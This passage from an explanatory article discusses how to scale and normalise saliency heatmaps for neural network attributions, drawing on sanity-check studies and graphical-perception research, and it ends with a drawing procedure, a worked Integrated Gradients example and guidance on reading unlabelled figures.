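Scrambling the network can also change how strong a map is, as in Fiddler AI's example, where the random network's attributions were negligible. Normalising each map separately removes this change from the test, which is probably the right choice here. Suppose a method draws the edges in a photograph and multiplies them by the logit. Scrambling the network would change the logit, and with it the strength of the whole map. On a shared scale the method would therefore pass the test, although its pattern has nothing to do with what the network learned.

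The choice of similarity measure and task can matter more than the choice of scale. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to its own image network, HiT, and found more similarity with Pearson's correlation than with rank correlation. Linear rescaling changes neither measure, so the gap must come from what they measure. Pearson's correlation gives a lot of weight to extreme pixels. For example, the maps (0, 1, 2, 100) and (2, 1, 0, 100) have a Pearson's correlation of 0.999 but a rank correlation of 0.2.

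*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) changed the task instead. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to recognise only one of them. An accurate map has to highlight that object and leave out the other, which a copy of the image's edges can't do. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed on these images.

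## Which scale should an analyst use for which question?

An analyst should use an image's own scale for questions about that image alone and a common scale for comparing images. Deciding which images the common scale should cover is usually harder. In the table below, "own maximum" means per-image max scaling, and "common maximum" means max scaling with one divisor for several maps.

| Question | Suitable scale | What the figure must state | What it cannot show |
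|---|---|---|---|
| Where in this image is the evidence? | Own maximum | That the scale belongs to this image; the peak in raw units | Whether the evidence is strong |
| Which image has stronger evidence? | Common maximum for all images compared | The common maximum; each image's total | Total evidence, if readers see only the colours |
| Is the target absent? | Fixed bounds from reference images with and without the target | The reference images; the bounds; the model's score | Whether the network missed the target |
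| Which parts favour one class over another? | Common maximum for both maps, or one map of the difference between the logits | Both classes and both logits | How a third class compares |
| Do two models use the same evidence? | One divisor per model, the same for all its images | Each model's divisor and accuracy | Which model is better |
| Do two methods agree? | One divisor per method, or ranks | Each method's unit | Which method found more evidence |
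| What does a group have in common? | Common maximum, or own maximum before averaging if only the typical pattern matters | The order of scaling and averaging; the number of images | What any one image looks like |
| How does the evidence change during a video? | Common maximum for all frames of the clip | Which frames set the scale; the clipped share | How this clip compares with others |
| Do new images differ from earlier ones? | Fixed reference bounds | The date of the bounds; the network's version; the share of pixels outside them | Whether the patients, the camera or the network changed |

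No scale can prove that a target is absent. In the *Visual-TCAV* experiment, fixed bounds kept images without the target almost blank, but a dark heatmap means only that the network responded weakly. If the network misses a small tumour, that patient's heatmap will be dark too. A figure used in screening should therefore also report the network's miss rate.

Two models need separate divisors because their logits can have different typical sizes. Suppose a typical dog photograph raises the "dog" logit by 12 in one model and by 4 in another, and the models are equally accurate. Dividing the first model's maps by 12 and the second's by 4 expresses each attribution as a share of that model's typical evidence for a dog. A region that adds 6 to the logit in the first model and 2 in the second then gets a total of 0.5 in both. Using the same divisor for all of a model's images preserves the differences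 between those images.

An analyst comparing two methods can't tell which is better from which map is brighter. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested methods on 166 people. Each participant saw maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME, which changes parts of an image and records how the output responds. Participants used the maps to estimate, among other things, how accurate a classifier was. Grad-CAM helped them most, Guided Backpropagation had the best mathematical scores, and trust and satisfaction didn't differ between methods. The study varied only the method, so the results don't show whether another colour scale would have helped or hindered participants.

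### What research on rows of small charts adds

Designers of statistical graphics face the same choice when they draw a row of small charts, known as small multiples. Pew Research Center typically gives all panels the same colours and axis ranges, so that ideally only the data changes. Penn State's *Making Sense of Maps* shows why with maps of population density in New Jersey and Vermont. When the two legends don't match, the darkest colour stands for a far higher density in one state than in the other, and readers find it almost impossible to judge how much the states differ.

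*Evaluation of methods for classifying epidemiological data on choropleth maps in series* (2002) provides the best measurement of this effect. Fifty-six people answered questions about nine series of maps of death rates in the United States. Matching the legends across a series made comparisons between maps about 28 per cent more accurate. These maps are closer to heatmaps than line charts are because they also use colour, but their colours come in a few distinct classes, and every map shows the same country. Heatmaps for a set of photographs have continuous colours, the objects move and change size, and the photograph usually shows through. The benefit for heatmaps could therefore be quite different from 28 per cent.

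The same experiment found that quantiles, which put equal numbers of areas into each colour class, were among the best ways to choose the classes. Applying quantiles to each heatmap separately would be risky, because every map would then have the same number of pixels in the top class, including maps of images without the target.

There is also evidence for separate scaling, at least for questions about relative change. *A Review and Collation of Graphical Perception Knowledge for Visualization Recommendation* (2021) describes an experiment with three kinds of line chart: separate panels on a linear scale, lines drawn together on a logarithmic scale, and indexed lines, which divide each series by its own value at a reference date. The indexed lines generally gave the most accurate answers, and people preferred them. An analyst could similarly divide the total attribution of each frame in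 a video by the total for the first frame. This would show whether the evidence doubled during the clip, but not whether it was strong to begin with.

Both kinds of scale can mislead. *Misinformed by Visualization* (2022) points out that two series on separate axes mislead a reader who doesn't notice the second axis, but that a good range for a single axis is also hard to choose. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) has an example of each problem. In one chart, separate axes make two people's test scores look about 1 per cent apart when the gap is 11 per cent. In another, the axis covers such a wide range that the rise in global temperature looks nearly flat, much as a weak attribution map looks black when it shares a scale with a very strong one.

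In *Keeping Multiple Views Consistent*, Qu and Hullman (2017) watched ten people use the charting program Tableau and warned them whenever two charts showed the same quantity on different scales. Some participants kept different scales because the charts weren't side by side, and one also worried that a common scale would leave too much white space. He still chose common axes for charts that readers were meant to compare, even though they took up "a lot of screen space". Another participant fixed her colour scale at 0 to 21 because the colours otherwise changed whenever she filtered the data. Global normalisation has the same problem when someone adds or removes an image.

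Qu and Hullman also propose that different quantities should have different hues. For saliency maps, that would mean one hue for Grad-CAM and another for Integrated Gradients, which might discourage readers from comparing the strength of their colours. But some participants rejected the rule because they wanted red to mean "high" or "bad" everywhere, and heatmap viewers probably expect the same. Qu and Hullman recorded what authors did and why, but not how well readers understood the charts.

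Colour is a weak way to show amounts in many panels at once. Fuchs, Fischer and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Alternative Glyph Designs for Time Series Data*, showed 24 people screens of 48 small charts and asked them, for example, to find the one with the highest value. Two of the four designs showed values by position or length, and two by colour on a scale from yellow to red. Purdue, Bertini and Tory (2026), in *The Now and Then*, summarise the study as finding that position and length worked better than colour for comparing values across charts. They also cite a study by Hosseinpour and colleagues in which accuracy fell steadily as the number of panels grew.

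A common colour scale may therefore help readers less than a common axis does, and comparing colours across 48 heatmaps is a poor way to find the strongest one. A small bar beside each heatmap, with its length proportional to the image's total attribution, should work better. Experiments by Purdue and colleagues on charts for monitoring patients or machines give some indirect support for this. People found large values 28 per cent faster when the size of a marker showed the latest value. For the simpler task of seeing whether a value had left its permitted range, colour worked better than a shaded band. A coloured frame around every heatmap whose total exceeds a limit would use colour in this way.

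### A procedure for drawing the maps

1. Write the question down, including what the reader is supposed to compare. "Does the network use the lesion?" is too vague to determine a scale. "Does the lesion add more to the melanoma logit in image A than in image B?" requires a common one.

2. Check that the values are comparable, starting with the output, baseline and input size. For Integrated Gradients, add up each map and compare the sum with the image's logit minus the baseline's logit. A large gap means that something went wrong, such as too few steps along the path or absolute values taken too early. If the values aren't comparable, give each map its own scale and make no claims about relative strength.

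3. Decide how to treat zero and negative values. Use max scaling for maps without negative values and a symmetric scale for signed maps. Sundararajan and colleagues advise showing experts both signs at first and dropping the negative attributions only if they are mostly redundant, as when they run along the other side of the same edges as the positive ones. In their own basic scheme, each sign has a separate scale, so a negative peak of −0.01 would look as strong as a positive peak of 0.1. A single divisor for both signs avoids this.

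4. Choose the set before looking at the pictures. It should contain all the images that the question covers, even if only six of them will appear in the figure. If more images will arrive later, compute fixed reference bounds from a separate collection and keep a record of it.

5. Clip only if the unclipped maps are illegible, and report the clipped share for each map as well as for the whole set, since a few strong maps may contain most of the clipped pixels.

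6. Draw both versions, one with separate scales for location and one with a common scale for strength, and label them clearly. If the common scale is logarithmic, readers will need numbers as well, since participants in *Lost in Magnitudes* reported difficulty estimating ratios on logarithmic bar charts.

7. Print each map's minimum, maximum and sum beside the model's score. Compute them from the raw map, before clipping or enlarging it. The same goes for the clean-up that Sundararajan and colleagues use to make maps less cluttered, which fills small holes and removes stray specks. It makes the picture easier to read but can change the sum.

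Fiddler AI would also let viewers adjust the display settings, and suggests looking at the numbers may be better than relying on colours. Adjustable settings are useful for exploring, but a published figure needs one stated setting that others can reproduce.

### An audit of three images

Suppose an analyst explains the "dog" logit for three photographs with Integrated Gradients and a black baseline. The photographs have logits of 9.5, 9.2 and 0.8, and the baseline has a logit of 0.5. By completeness, the attributions for each photograph must add up to its logit minus the baseline's, which gives 9.0, 8.7 and 0.3. The analyst confirms that they do and then compares the maps under per-image and global normalisation.

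| Image | Total, in logits | Peak attribution | Peak on own scale | Peak on common scale | Total divided by peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.0 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Second | 8.7 | 0.009 | 1 | 0.1 | 967 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.003 | 1 | 0.03 | 100 |

With separate scales, the strongest pixel in every photograph gets the top colour, so all three look equally strong. Judging by the total amount of colour would mislead a reader even more. The last column gives this total, calculated by dividing each map by its own peak and summing the result. The second photograph has almost ten times as much colour as the first, and the third has exactly as much as the first, although its evidence is 30 times weaker.

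On the common scale, the three maps peak at grey levels of about 255, 25 and 8. The third map now looks weak, which is correct. But the second looks weak too, because its evidence is spread over at least 967 pixels, and a reader would probably group it with the third. Only the printed totals show that the first and second photographs contain nearly equal evidence.

The analyst can make this visible by adding up the attributions in tiles before scaling. Suppose the evidence fills a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in the first and third photographs, and one of about 31 by 31 in the second. If each patch lies within one tile of 32 by 32 pixels, the brightest tiles in the first, second and third photographs have sums of 9.0, 8.7 and 0.3, which scale to levels 255, 246 and 8 in that order. The resulting map is coarse, with only 7 by 7 tiles for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A patch that crosses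 the border between tiles would also look weaker than it is.

Positive and negative attributions can cancel to give the total of 0.3, so the analyst also adds up each sign separately. If the two sums are 0.4 and −0.1, there was little evidence either way. If they are 6.3 and −6.0, the photograph may well contain a dog, with the evidence for it largely offset by something else in the picture.

A caption for the finished figure could read: "These maps show Integrated Gradients for the 'dog' logit with a black baseline. Each map in the top row is divided by its own peak, and all maps in the bottom row are divided by 0.09. No values are clipped. The map totals are 9.0, 8.7 and 0.3 logits, and the model scores are 9.5, 9.2 and 0.8."

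### Reading a figure that doesn't state its scale

Most published heatmaps have much shorter captions. If a caption doesn't mention scaling, the best guess is that each map has its own scale, because that is the default in most of the common software. The panels often provide further clues.

| Appearance of the panels | Most likely scaling |
|---|---|
| Every panel has a small spot in the top colour | Each map divided by its own maximum |
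| Every panel has about the same area in the top colour | Each map clipped at its own percentile |
| One panel reaches the top colour and the others are fainter | Common maximum, no clipping |
| Some panels have large areas in the top colour and others are almost blank | Common scale with clipping |
| The empty background has a different colour in each panel | Min-max rescaling of signed maps, each with its own minimum |

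The panels that should be faint are the most useful for telling whether maps share a scale. If the map for a class with a probability of 1 per cent is as vivid as the map for the predicted class, or a network with random weights produces colours as strong as a trained one, the maps probably have separate scales.

None of these clues is conclusive. Three similar images can all come close to the top of a common scale. A blank panel can also occur with separate scales, for example when Grad-CAM has set a whole map to zero. If no panel reaches the top colour, the maximum may come from an image that isn't in the figure. A colour bar labelled from 0 to 1, or from "low" to "high", doesn't help, because both kinds of scaling can produce one. One bar in raw units for the whole figure is good evidence of a common scale.

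When the maps probably have separate scales, a reader should discount any claim about strength that rests on the colours alone. Suppose a paper on lung disease makes these four claims:

- "The network focuses on the upper left lung in this patient." The figure supports this, because rescaling doesn't move the strongest region.
- "The network responds more strongly to the lesion in severe cases." The colours can't support this. The paper would need raw attributions or totals.
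- "In healthy patients, the network still relies on the lung borders." The borders may have the largest attributions in those images and still add almost nothing to the score.
- "The network ignores the background." A dark background has only weak attributions relative to the peak. With thousands of pixels, they can add up to more than the bright region.

An analyst can safely make claims about how concentrated a map is if the map was only divided by the maximum, but not if it was clipped or had a high minimum subtracted.

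Readers who need to compare strength can ask the authors for each map's minimum and maximum, then use them to label the colour bars in raw units. To redraw the panels on a common scale, they also need the scaled arrays.
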